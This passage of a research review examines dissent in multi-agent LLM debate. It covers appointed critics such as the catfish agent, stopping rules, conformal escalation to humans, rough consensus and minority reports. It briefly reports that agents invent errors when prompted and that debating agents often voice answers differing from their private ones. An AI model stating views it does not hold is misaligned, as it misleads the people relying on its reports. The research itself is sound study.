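Agents told to look for errors can invent them. In one of the paper's examples, the agents had to decode "HQFUBSWHG ZRUG" by shifting each letter back three places, which gives "ENCRYPTED WORD". An agent given the anti-conformity prompt criticised a peer that had decoded it correctly and insisted that the second word also meant "encrypted", but then chose the correct option. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt can make weaker models stubborn, and recommend choosing between the two prompts according to the task.

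### A critic for clinical questions

*Silence is Not Consensus* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a critic for medical questions, built to prevent silent agreement, in which agents settle on a diagnosis without discussing it. The critic is called the catfish agent, after the story that a catfish in a tank of sardines keeps them moving. Silent agreement occurred on 61% to 89% of difficult questions in two existing medical protocols, compared with 11% to 17% with the catfish agent.

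A moderator agent first rates each case as basic, intermediate or advanced. On a basic case, the catfish agent only reviews the moderator's diagnosis. On an intermediate case, it joins a panel of specialist agents and watches for weak reasoning or overlooked diagnoses. It asks gentle questions if the others are converging on thin evidence and challenges them sharply if they agree quickly and uncritically. On an advanced case, it moves between several teams and chooses its own specialty. The agent may also decide not to intervene, so its instructions are less rigid than those of an ordinary devil's advocate.

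Removing the catfish agent from the system lowered accuracy on difficult MedQA questions from 50% to 36%, with GPT-4o in every role. Accuracy was 39% with the agent only alongside the moderator, 44% with it only in the teams, and 45% with it in both places but not adjusting its tone. These percentages come from about 100 questions, so the smaller differences could be chance. The experiment also didn't test an additional agent that only asked the specialists to check their answers, so some of the gain may come from extra reconsideration rather than dissent.

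The evidence that silence causes errors is weaker than Wang and colleagues suggest. They call silent agreement a dominant type of failure because, for example, it occurred in 61.9% of one protocol's errors on MedQA. But that protocol's agents were silent on 64% of all questions, so silence was no more common when they were wrong. In the other three comparisons, silence was more common among errors by 1.7 to 7.1 percentage points.

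The difficult questions also came from a benchmark that selected them partly because models did poorly on them. On the PubMedQA questions, where the possible answers are yes, no and maybe, GPT-4o alone was right 9% of the time, far below the third expected from guessing. The system with the catfish agent scored 37%. On questions like these, almost anything that makes agents abandon their first answer will improve accuracy.

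### Objections to correct answers

A critic that objects whether or not the group is right can do harm as well as good. Let *q* be the share of questions on which the group is right before the critic speaks. The critic leads the group from a wrong answer to the right one with probability *a*, and from the right answer to a wrong one with probability *b*. It improves accuracy only if

(1 − *q*)*a* > *qb*

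Suppose the critic corrects 30% of the group's wrong answers (*a* = 0.30) and spoils 15% of its right ones (*b* = 0.15). If the group starts at 36% accuracy, as the medical agents did without the catfish agent, accuracy rises to about 50%. If it starts at 75%, the same critic lowers accuracy to about 71%. Tests on deliberately difficult questions are therefore weak evidence of whether a critic would help on ordinary ones.

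Some protocols do not let the critic concede. The "devil" agent in *RedDebate* (2025), a protocol for making models' responses safer, must reject other agents' responses "regardless of their correctness" and point out even speculative flaws. This could be harmful where agents cannot easily check an argument. In Hao and colleagues' test, convincing false arguments made agents more likely to accept a wrong answer, and a critic that must always object has to produce such arguments whenever the group is right.

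Other designs limit the damage by separating criticism from judgement. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026), an advocate describes only an essay's strengths and a skeptic only its weaknesses, and neither may give a score. Whoever assigns the score knows that both accounts are one-sided. *DEBATE* (2024) also had one agent criticise the others' arguments when scoring texts, and outperformed the best earlier methods on two benchmarks. *Dialectic-Med*, by Lu and Su, describes a system for medical images in which an opponent challenges the agent that proposes a diagnosis, to stop that agent from inventing visual details that support its first guess. The opponent can check these details against the image.

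The critic's place in the speaking order also matters. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found that having the agent with the correct answer speak last, which they call "Truth Last", improved performance on reasoning tasks by up to 22%. In practice nobody knows in advance which agent is right, so they use consistency among independent agents as a substitute. If late speakers have that much influence, always giving the critic the last word may add weight to its mistakes.

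### Whether agents can dissent sincerely

For an AI agent, sincerity can only mean something observable. One can call an agent's dissent sincere if the agent gives the same answer when it works alone, without an instruction to oppose anyone. This definition doesn't require the agent to have beliefs. An appointed critic may attack the answer it would give alone. This is the reverse of withholding, in which an agent keeps back a dissenting answer that it would give alone.

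Much of the human explanation does not apply to AI agents. An agent has no standing in the group to lose, and the same model can argue either side with equal fluency. But as with people, an agent's disagreement is in itself evidence that the group is wrong only if the agent was not assigned to disagree. Suppose a panel is right 75% of the time, and a separate model disagrees with it in 40% of the cases where the panel is wrong but only 10% of those where it is right. When the model disagrees, the chance that the panel is right falls from 75% to about 43%. An appointed critic objects in every case, so the chance stays at 75% unless the content of the objection changes it.

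A critic running on the panel's own model may also object to a correct step in the gem calculation and overlook a misreading that all the copies share. A different model has a somewhat better chance of noticing the misreading.

Researchers have tested parts of this comparison. Wu and colleagues appointed no critic for their logic puzzles. Each agent had to say which of the others it agreed and disagreed with and why, so any opposition came from the agents' own solutions. Strong agents' correct solutions often spread. When Wynn and colleagues mixed models, though, many teams became less accurate after debating. Tillmann reports that using different model families was the main source of improvement in some papers. In Sela's mixed panels, each model kept the same assigned value throughout, so the effect of the model cannot be separated from the effect of the value.

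Liang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 debate each other, with GPT-4 as judge. The judge chose GPT-4's answer more often whether GPT-4 spoke first (120 to 77) or played the opponent (136 to 52). They interpret this as a bias toward the judge's own model, but GPT-4 was also the stronger model and may have been right more often. Under either explanation, which model gave the answer mattered more than which side was told to object.

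None of these experiments directly compares an appointed critic with a model that actually disagrees. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey's design for human groups could be adapted to do so. A second model would answer each question alone, and the experiment would use only the questions on which it disagreed with the panel. The second model would defend its answer on half of these questions, and a copy of the panel's model would be instructed to defend the second model's answer on the other half. If the second model persuaded the panel more often than the copy did when the answer was right, but not when it was wrong, sincere dissent would have a benefit beyond supplying a different answer. If the two had the same results, the value of a different model would lie in finding the alternative answer, which any capable agent could then defend.

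## Ending a debate without agreement

Dissent can correct a group only while the debate is running. Many protocols stop the debate as soon as every agent gives the same answer. This rule is simple because a program only has to compare the answers, and it uses little compute because agents usually agree early. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had three agents on different models debate multiple-choice questions from eight subjects in MMLU-Pro. The debates had up to four rounds, counting the agents' separate first answers as a round. When the agents became unanimous, they did so after 1.4 to 1.8 rounds on average, depending on the subject.

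The agents may all agree on a wrong answer. They disagreed at first on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions, and 469 of these (23.9%) ended in wrong consensus. The share ranged from 12.1% in mathematics to 34.8% in law. The agents also reached wrong consensus on 117 questions on which they had agreed at the start, so a program that acts on unanimity would be wrong on 586 questions in all, or about one in seven.

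About 5% of the questions on which the agents initially agreed ended in wrong consensus, compared with 23.9% of the disputed ones. Questions that divide agents are probably harder, which may explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues attribute the wrong consensus to social reinforcement, but they did not check how many of the 469 cases would have ended the same way if the agents had revised their answers alone. A majority vote was still more accurate after the debates than before in all eight subjects, but agreement at the end of a debate is not enough reason to act on the answer.

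### Rules that can stop a divided panel

Several other rules let a debate end while the agents still disagree. Most of them then produce a single answer anyway.

| The debate ends when | Can the agents still be divided? | What happens if they are |
|---|---|---|
| All agents give the same answer | Only at the round limit | Usually a majority vote |
| A fixed number of rounds is over | Yes | A vote or a judge's decision |
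| Another round no longer changes the results | Yes | A majority vote |
| A running measure of agreement is high or low enough | Yes | An answer with a warning, or a handover to a stronger model or a human |
| Two agents agree, keep swapping answers or reach deadlock | Yes | A weighted vote by additional agents |
| A lead agent is confident | Yes | The lead agent's answer |

A fixed number of rounds makes the number of model calls predictable, but uses as many on easy questions as on hard ones. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, compared five rounds of debate (15 model calls per question) with a single vote (three calls) among GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy was 93.8% for the debate and 94.4% for the vote on MMLU, and 99.0% for both on GSM8K. These benchmarks are too easy for such models to show much benefit from debate, but a fixed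 rule would have run the extra rounds anyway. Free-MAD, which scores answers across all rounds, also needs no agreement at the end.

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, stop a debate when another round would change little. Their agents act as judges, for example by deciding which of two responses is better. After each round, the program counts how many judges were correct on each question and fits a curve to the counts. It then finds the largest gap between this round's cumulative curve and the last round's, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For example, if the share of the curve's weight at or below a correct rate of one half falls from 30% to 27%, the gap at that point is 0.03. The debate stops when the statistic stays below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

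Seven judges that split four to three in every round can satisfy this rule, and the majority then wins. Accuracy can also settle at a lower level than before the debate. On the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench, Llama-3.1-8B judges scored 74.0% with debate and 81.8% with a simple majority vote, although debate helped on some other benchmarks. The rule, as Hu and colleagues describe it, counts correct decisions, so it requires an answer key. A designer without one would have to track the spread of the answers instead.

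Morandi adapts a test that the statistician Abraham Wald devised for choosing between two hypotheses with as few observations as possible. After each round, a judge model gives a score *s* between 0 and 1 for how closely the agents' positions match. The program adds up

log[*f*₁(*s*)/*f*₀(*s*)]

where *f*₁ describes the scores expected from debates that have converged and *f*₀ those expected from debates that have not. If the designer tolerates a 5% chance of error in each direction, the debate ends with "consensus" when the total reaches 2.94 and with "no consensus" when it falls to −2.94. Otherwise it continues, up to a limit of eight rounds. In one worked example, a first score of 0.85 adds 4.71 and ends the debate at once. A score of 0.20 adds −3.93 and also ends it, while a score near 0.55 adds almost nothing, so another round follows.

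This test can therefore end a hopeless debate early and label it hopeless. But it still relies on agreement, which may not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the experiment with real models, Morandi fitted the two curves to debates that had ended in right and wrong answers. On GSM8K, the fitted average score was 0.85 for right answers and 0.38 for wrong ones. On MMLU, it was 0.93 for right answers and 0.95 for wrong ones, so the score did not help tell them apart. There, 99.5% of the debates ran to the limit, using about twice as much compute as five fixed rounds.

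Those curves rest on little evidence, because each pair came from only 40 questions. Given the models' accuracy, one would expect about one wrong answer among 40 GSM8K questions and two or three among 40 MMLU questions. On GSM8K, the test usually stopped the debate after one round and about four calls, with 97.0% accuracy. This used far less compute than five rounds, but the single vote used even less and scored 99.0%.

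*HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) ends a debate when it has stopped producing anything new. Two agents running on different models first answer independently, and if they agree, the program returns their answer. Otherwise they criticise each other's reasoning while the program keeps two counters. One counts the times in a row that the agents swap answers, and the other counts the times in a row that both keep their answers and still disagree. The debate stops when either counter reaches two. For example, if the agents answer A and B three rounds in a row, they have both kept their answers twice and are in deadlock. If the second agent switches from B to C during those rounds, the count returns to zero.

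After a deadlock, the program calls in more agents. Some answer without seeing the debate, a larger number review a summary of it, and a weighted vote decides. This worked reasonably well on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the program scored 54.0% and the next-best method 51.0%. But when two agents each have a good case, their disagreement may be what Landemore and Page call positive dissensus, and the user never hears about it.

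The lead-agent rule comes from *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*. The leader answers alone, and the program checks the probability the model assigned to each token. If any token is too uncertain, the program brings in a critic, then a supporter and sometimes an expert, and lets the leader revise after each. The debate ends once the leader's answer passes the check, even if the other agents disagree. This takes little more compute than running one agent, but the program never brings in a critic if the leader's first answer is confident and wrong.

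### Keeping every plausible answer

Wang and colleagues propose a method called Conformal Social Choice, which decides whether the panel's answer is safe to act on without asking whether the agents agree. It works in five steps:

1. Each agent gives a probability for every possible answer, and the program averages them.
2. The program runs the same debate on *n* calibration questions whose answers are known. For each, it records a score of 1 minus the average probability that the agents gave the correct answer.
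3. It sorts these scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate that the designer will tolerate. This score is called *q*.
4. For a new question, it keeps every answer whose average probability is at least 1 − *q*, the inclusion threshold.
5. If one answer remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, it escalates the case, which means handing it to a human, along with the list. If none remains, a human reviews the question from scratch.

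Suppose there are 99 calibration questions and α is 0.05. The program takes the 95th score, and if that is 0.75, the inclusion threshold is 0.25. On a new question, three agents each give A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1. They all favour A, so the program would act on A under a unanimity rule. But the average probabilities are the same as each agent's, so both A and B pass the threshold, and the case goes to a human.

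The method can also let the system act when the agents disagree. If two agents give A 0.9 and B 0.1, while a third gives A 0.4, B 0.5 and C 0.1, the averages are about 0.73 for A, 0.23 for B and 0.03 for C. Only A passes, so the system acts on it although one agent preferred B. The result depends on how much probability the agents leave to the alternatives, and agents who agree hesitantly can leave more than agents who disagree.

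If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 calibration questions, the calibration step guarantees at least a 95% chance that the list contains the correct answer. This is because the new question's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and the correct answer is on the list whenever that score is no higher than the 95th calibration score. The guarantee holds even if the agents' probabilities are inaccurate, although poor ones make the lists longer. In the experiments, which also covered GPQA and the logic benchmark LogiQA, the lists contained the correct answer 93.0% to 97.6% of the time, against a target of 95%.

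However, the guarantee applies to all questions taken together. When the system acts on a single remaining answer, it may be right less than 95% of the time, since the errors could be concentrated in those cases. The guarantee also holds only if the designer chooses the round in advance. It does not cover a system that stops in whichever round first leaves one answer, because that system has several chances to settle on a wrong answer to each question.

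Because the method needs an answer key, a council could not use it to decide whether to close the shopping street. It could help the council forecast side-street traffic if the council had enough comparable forecasts with known outcomes and turned the forecast into a fixed set of options.

### What escalation costs

In the final round, with a 95% target, the method left more than one answer open in 81.9% of the 586 cases where the agents agreed on a wrong answer. It thus flagged 480 errors that a rule based on unanimity would have acted on, but it also flagged 31.9% of the 3,434 cases where the agents agreed on the right answer. About 2.3 correct unanimous answers therefore reached a human for every wrong one.

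These totals hide large differences between subjects.

| Subject | Wrong consensus flagged | Correct consensus flagged | Questions settled without a human | Accuracy, stopping at unanimity | Accuracy, stopping at one remaining answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% | 6.2% | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Engineering | 88.0% | 41.1% | 52.6% | 82.6% | 95.5% |
| Physics | 70.7% | 8.4% | 87.2% | 90.9% | 95.7% |
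| Mathematics | 11.4% | 0.6% | 98.2% | 94.9% | 94.6% |

(The last three columns describe adaptive stopping. Both accuracy columns cover only questions that the rule in question settled before the final round.)

Wang and colleagues report their largest gain, 22.1 percentage points, in law. They call it a selection effect, because the system is more accurate on the questions it settles and leaves the harder ones to people. The gain also rests on very few questions, since the method settled only about 30 of the 551 law questions before the final round and got 27 right. The unanimity rule acted on most of the 551.

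In law, nearly every unanimous answer received a flag, so a flag was almost no help in telling whether the agents were wrong. The agents were sometimes so confident in a wrong answer that they gave the correct one almost no probability. To keep the correct answer on 95% of the lists, the inclusion threshold had to fall to about 0.003. An answer could then stay on the list if just one agent gave it about a 1% chance. The average list had 6.9 of the ten options, which would save a lawyer little work.

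Debate can worsen this by making agents more certain of their errors. In law, the threshold fell from about 0.02 for the agents' first answers to 0.003 in the last round. When Wang and colleagues set a stricter target of 99%, the lists grew from round to round and often included nearly every option.

Whether escalation is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do. About 30% of the unanimous answers that the method flagged were wrong. If a reviewer always finds the right answer, checking such a case is worthwhile when the expense of a review is less than about 30% of the loss a wrong action would cause. That condition is easily met for a drug prescription but not for a quiz answer. In physics, about 46% of the flagged unanimous answers were wrong, compared with 9% of all unanimous answers, so reviewers' time would be much better spent there than in law. No people reviewed the cases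 in the experiment, so it is unknown how often they would have chosen correctly or how much the lists would have helped them.

A much simpler rule did about as well. It escalated a case whenever the average probability of the leading answer was below 0.95, and it flagged 79.4% of wrong consensuses and 26.8% of correct ones. It missed about 15 more errors than the conformal method but led to about 175 fewer unnecessary reviews. Two other simple rules, which Wang and colleagues tuned on the calibration questions, flagged about 80% of the errors. A designer who only needs to know when to call a human could start with a simple threshold. The conformal method adds the guarantee for a fixed round and a list of the answers still open.

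That list contains no reasons, though. A reviewer who receives "A or B" does not learn whether any agent preferred B, or why. A written minority report could include that information.

### Answering objections instead of counting supporters

A debate can also end when the group has dealt with every objection, even if the objectors still disagree. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, works this way and calls the result rough consensus. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014, RFC 7282) describes the principles but does not bind working groups to any procedure.

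The chair of a working group should ask whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, and why, rather than whether everyone likes it. The group may then change the proposal or decide that the objection does not justify changing it. If the group leaves the proposal unchanged, the chair must be satisfied that it considered the objection properly and must explain the reasons to the objector. The objector may still disagree and may appeal.

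Under this rule, a large majority may not be enough. Resnick imagines a group in which 100 people support a protocol and a few warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, there is no rough consensus. In another example, an engineer loses the argument for an algorithm and recruits 100 colleagues to demand it. If they have no new information when the chair asks for it, the chair can still declare rough consensus against them.

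Resnick also does not count giving in as agreement. If people drop a serious technical objection because they are tired of arguing, or because someone else has promised to drop one in return, the group still has to answer it. The rule would be useful for AI agents, which often give up correct answers when the others disagree. A program could keep a list of objections and require an answer to each one, even after the agent that raised it has joined the majority.

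Suppose two of the five agents object that closing the street would stop deliveries, and then switch to "close it" without getting a reply. The debate would end there if the rule were unanimity, but under rough consensus it would continue until someone addressed the objection, perhaps by proposing hours when vans could enter. It could then end even if the two agents still opposed the closure.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as an answer. Resnick relies on a chair with enough technical knowledge to judge whether the group has answered the objection. An AI chair might accept a fluent but false reply, much as GPT-4o accepted convincing false arguments in Hao and colleagues' test. Agents can also generate trivial objections indefinitely, so the chair would need authority to dismiss them, and the program would still need a round limit. If the debate reached that limit, the program could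 escalate the case with any unanswered objections.

Some objections on a contested question have no answer that the objector must accept. Setting delivery hours may solve the problem of the vans, but no argument shows that a resident ought to value clean air more than a short drive. A chair who declared the resident's objection "answered" would be imposing a preference. IETF engineers also make trade-offs, but they can test a proposal against their project's technical requirements.

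The evidence for rough consensus comes from experience. In the memo, Resnick says that voting at the IETF has encouraged people to manipulate the process and led to worse technical results, but does not compare the IETF with similar groups that vote. Resnick also admits that many IETF decisions had become hard to distinguish from votes.

### Talking together and acting separately

Some tasks do not need a joint answer. In *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement* (Wu and Ito, 2025), agents exchanged information and then either voted on one action for the whole team or chose their actions separately.

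In the main experiment, the agents controlled drones on a ten-by-ten grid. Fires and other disasters grew or shrank unpredictably, and the agents received reports that sometimes contradicted each other. Each drone carried limited supplies. Agents usually had different priorities, such as treating casualties, limiting travel costs or protecting infrastructure. The main measure was coverage, the share of disasters contained within two rounds of becoming severe.

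| How the drones chose their targets | Coverage |
|---|---:|
| Discussion, then separate choices | 95.2% |
| The same, but with identical instructions for every agent | 89.2% |
| Separate choices without discussion | 84.3% |
| Random choices | 75.4% |
| Discussion, then a vote on one target for all | 67.9% |
| A single model | 62.8% |

Separate choices beat the vote by 27 percentage points, and the gap was wider when disasters changed often than when they were fairly stable. But the vote sent every drone to the same place, so it could hardly deal with several fires at once, and even random choices did better. Wu and Ito did not test a vote on a plan that gave each drone a different target, which would have combined agreement with wide coverage. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against identical actions than against agreement.

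The comparison with drones that never communicated is more informative. Their coverage was 84.3%, so discussion seems to have added about 11 percentage points when each agent stayed free to choose. An agent that learned two drones were already heading for one fire could go to another.

Wu and Ito also found that coverage was highest when the agents' choices differed moderately. It averaged less than 80% when all the agents chose the same target, peaked when the targets were on average about 2 to 3.5 squares from their midpoint, and fell again when they were further apart. Because the choices were places on a map, the difference between them measures how far the drones spread out, and agents that fully agreed on a plan could spread out just as far.

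Wu and Ito describe the study as exploratory. They ran each setting five times with models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Llama 2. They report similar benefits in two other simulations, one about containing misinformation and one about paying for a shared good. In both, the consensus condition again made agents act alike, by checking the same source of misinformation or paying the same amount.

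Agents looking for a software fault could likewise share test results while each investigates a different possible cause. The council must choose one rule for each street, but it could try different delivery hours on two similar streets and compare the results before choosing a rule for both.

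## Recording the minority view

A group that has to give one answer can still pass on the losing view and the reasons for it in a minority report. Courts and intelligence agencies were recording dissent long before AI agents existed. Their experience is only observational evidence, since nobody has randomly assigned courts to publish or suppress dissents.

### Courts with and without dissents

A US Supreme Court justice who disagrees with a ruling can publish a signed opinion explaining why. Supporters of this practice argue that the majority writes more carefully when it has to answer a colleague's draft dissent, and that later judges can take up the losing argument. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), John Marshall Harlan was the only justice to reject racial segregation on trains. When the Court ruled on segregated schools in 1954, it turned against the doctrine he had opposed.

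The Court of Justice of the European Union issues a single judgment and keeps its judges' votes secret. One reason is to protect the judges' independence. National governments appoint them for renewable six-year terms, so a judge who voted publicly against her own government might not be reappointed. Another reason is to strengthen the judgment's authority. Courts in every member state have to apply it, and a single text leaves them less room to pick the opinion they prefer. Critics reply that a text on which opposing judges had to agree can be vague on the points where they disagreed.

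The European Court of Human Rights also has judges from many countries, but it publishes their separate opinions. Since 2010 its judges have served a single nine-year term, which fits the argument about independence. However, the court already published dissents when its judges could seek re-election, so a court with renewable terms can work without keeping dissents secret.

These comparisons cannot show which practice produces better rulings. The courts differ in their history, their cases and how they choose judges, and most rulings cannot be checked against a known correct answer. The reasons for secrecy also do not all apply equally to AI agents. An agent does not need a secret vote to protect its job, because it has none to lose. But a program that acts on a panel's answer may need a single clear instruction, much as national courts do. A minority report can meet that need if it keeps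 the decision separate from the dissent.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Most of them concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research recorded a dissent in the same document, arguing that the evidence for this was not compelling. Other agencies thought that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, while the bureau thought they were more likely meant for artillery rockets. It also called claims that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

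After the invasion, inspectors concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and found no concerted effort to restart it. The dissent had been better founded than the majority view, but it did not stop Congress from authorising the use of force less than two weeks after the estimate appeared. That decision did not rest on the estimate alone, so a more prominent dissent might have made no difference. Still, a reader could easily have missed part of the dissent, because the remark about African uranium appeared in an annex about aluminium tubes.

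Such cases do not show that minorities are usually right. The bureau did not dissent from the mistaken judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. People also remember dissents that later events confirmed and forget most of the others. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 dissents are right, and that people remember half of the right ones but only 1% of the wrong ones. They will remember 50 right dissents and nine wrong ones, so about 85% of the dissents they remember will be right, compared with 10% of all dissents. Finding the true rate requires counting every dissent, including those that proved wrong.

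### How often an outvoted agent is right

Experimenters can do that count for AI agents on questions with a known answer. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three agents answer 1,754 questions from six benchmarks. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and each had a different role, such as a strict auditor who resists conformity. They answered alone, then debated for two rounds, saying in each round whether they had changed their position and why.

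The final vote was two to one on 686 questions (39.1%), and the outvoted agent was right on 175 of those (25.5%). Majority voting answered 74.3% of all questions correctly. Adopting the dissenter's answer whenever it was right would have raised this to 84.3%, so dissent could have added at most ten percentage points. On about 61% of the questions the majority got wrong, no lone dissenter had the right answer, so even a perfect record of dissent would not have contained it.

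To recover some of those points, He and colleagues trained a small statistical program on 22 features of each debate. The features describe whether agents changed their answers, how often they endorsed each side's reasoning, and GPT-4o's ratings of the arguments. The program uses them to estimate the probability that the minority is right and reverses the majority only if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The researchers trained it repeatedly, each time using four-fifths of the split cases and testing it on the remaining fifth.

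| Benchmark | Two-to-one splits | Minority right | Right reversals | Wrong reversals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 33 | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 115 | 54 | 3 | 2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76 | 16 | 11 | 0 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 236 | 49 | 16 | 7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76 | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 150 | 21 | 1 | 0 |
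| Total | 686 | 175 | 39 | 9 |

The program reversed 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, for a net gain of 30 questions, or 1.71 percentage points. It left the other 136 correct minorities outvoted. It did best on school mathematics, where a dissenter can point to a specific arithmetic error. On CommonsenseQA, where the minority was right almost half the time, it identified only three of 54 correct minorities.

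Even the 1.71-point gain may be an overestimate. He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they used to measure the gain. A threshold high enough to prevent nearly all reversals would have produced a gain of about zero, so positive results on all six benchmarks are less impressive than they seem. With the best single threshold for all six, the gain was 1.08 points.

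They also had GPT-4o read the debates and decide which side was right. By their count, it correctly reversed 70 majority answers and wrongly reversed 94, which lowered accuracy by 1.37 points. They attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters. The comparison somewhat favours their own program, though, because the program could leave doubtful cases alone and had thresholds tuned with the answer key, while GPT-4o had no such tuning.

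The count of wrong reversals may also be too high. He and colleagues treat the majority as right in all 511 splits where the minority was wrong, but both sides can be wrong when a question has several options. Their totals would mean that the panel was right about 74% of the time whether or not it split two to one, whereas Hao and colleagues found a large difference in accuracy between unanimous and divided panels. If both sides were wrong in at least 25 of the judge's 94 wrong reversals, the judge would have improved accuracy slightly.

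If dissenters are right one time in four, always following the majority works much better than always siding with the minority, but a one-in-four chance of error is far too high to ignore when the answer concerns a drug dose. A minority report is useful here because nobody has to decide in advance which dissents are correct. The reader may know something that no agent knew, or be able to run a test.

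### Systems that show who disagrees

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), an early system for displaying dissent, dealt with human disagreement over whether online comments are toxic. Developers usually train programs to make this judgement using the majority label from several people, which hides the others' views. Gordon and colleagues instead trained a model to predict how each labeller would judge a new comment.

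The user chooses the composition of a jury, for instance six women and six men, divided equally among four ethnic groups. The program repeatedly draws matching juries from the labellers, predicts each juror's verdict and combines the results. It shows the user how each juror would probably vote, and can find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision. When 18 moderators of online communities composed their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed.

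This lets the user see which jurors disagree, but the predicted votes don't include reasons. Each juror corresponds to a real person who labelled other comments, which gives the predictions a basis that invented agents lack. The model's average error in predicting individual jurors' ratings was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts one verdict for everyone.

*Weighted Multi-Expert Synthesis for High-Stakes Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) describes Meta Council, a system that includes written dissent in its output. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher whose contact address is at the system's own domain. Several agents with detailed professional roles analyse a question separately, without debating it. Each gives a recommendation, its confidence, the risks it identifies and the points on which a reasonable expert might disagree with it. Another model then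 writes a single document with a recommended action and a section of dissenting views, which names the agent behind each view and states that agent's weight and confidence.

Because the agents never read each other's answers, they cannot give in to the majority, but they also cannot correct each other. A more serious problem is that every agent is instructed to give possible objections. In panels running on the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, an average of 4.4 to 5.0 of the five agents raised dissenting points, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 in panels running on Claude Haiku 4.5. If nearly every agent objects on every question, the existence of an objection is no better evidence about the answer than an objection from an appointed devil's advocate.

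Liu's evaluation cannot show whether the recorded dissents were any good. An automatic measure of their correctness stayed near zero in every experiment, which Liu attributes to the difficulty of scoring free text against multiple-choice answers, and no people evaluated the documents. The documents' overall confidence averaged 0.50 in every reported comparison, whether the combined answers were right 50% or 75% of the time, so readers could not have used it to tell which answers to doubt.

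The combined answer was not reliably better, either. With Qwen on 20 questions from mixed subjects, it was right 75% of the time, against 80% for a majority vote and 50% for the most confident agent. But the most confident agent beat the combined answer by 75% to 50% on 20 legal questions and by 80% to 50% on 20 software questions. A good record of dissent could matter most in such cases, since the losing answer would sometimes have been right, but Liu did not test whether readers could recover that answer.

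### What a useful report contains

Readers can see from a count such as "three to two" that the agents disagreed, but the count doesn't help them settle the disagreement. Suppose the agents discussing the shopping street began three to two in favour of closing it and ended four to one. A short report to the council could look like this.

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer and votes | Close the street: three to two before discussion, four to one after it |
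| Rival answer | Keep the street open to cars |
| Reasons | Shops could not receive deliveries, and some residents cannot walk from the nearest open road |
| What would decide it | A month's trial would show how many deliveries fail; how much weight access deserves is for the council to judge |
| History | One agent that opposed closure joined the majority in the second round without naming a new reason, and still opposed closure in a private query |

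The rival answer has to be specific enough to act on. Experiments with models as readers suggest that stating the answer, even without an argument, accounts for much of a dissent's effect. In *Not Just RLHF* (2026), a model accepted a wrong answer about 98% of the time when three peers all argued for it. When one of the three argued for the correct answer instead, the rate fell to 24.5% or 44.3%, depending on how the program presented the messages. When the dissenter stated the correct answer without arguing for it, the rate fell to 34.8% or 55.3%.

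The dissenter in that experiment was always right, however. Most dissenters in He and colleagues' debates were wrong, so a reader also needs the agents' reasons to tell a good objection from a bad one. The program should copy those reasons from the agents' opening statements, because agents often drop relevant facts during discussion. It should also state whether anyone told the dissenter to disagree.

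A reader can investigate a disagreement when the report identifies the evidence that would settle it. In the gem problem, the report could cite the line where two calculations diverge.

The history matters because the final vote does not show whether the agent that switched learned something, such as a plan for morning deliveries, or merely gave in. The transcript may not show this either. In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), agents whose private answer was false openly endorsed that answer in only 34.3% of their messages. The paper recommends recording each agent's private answer in every round, which requires an extra query each time.

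When the agents agree from the start, there is no minority view to record. They may still all be wrong, so the absence of a minority report should not reassure the reader. When there is strong dissent, a designer can have the system escalate the decision to a human.

### Whether readers decide better

No experiment appears to have compared the decisions of readers given an AI panel's answer with a written minority report to those of readers given the same answer alone. Chen and colleagues' proof concerns an ideal judge, so it does not establish how a minority report would affect real readers' decisions.

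The closest evidence comes from *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026). In the part of the study that bears on dissent, participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. Each participant answered, read advice from one, three or five AI advisors, and then answered again. The advisors were simple prediction programs that were each right on 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

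The table covers panels of three and only the cases where a participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Prediction | Kept a right answer, unanimous panel | Kept a right answer, split panel | Adopted right advice, unanimous panel | Adopted right advice, split panel |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

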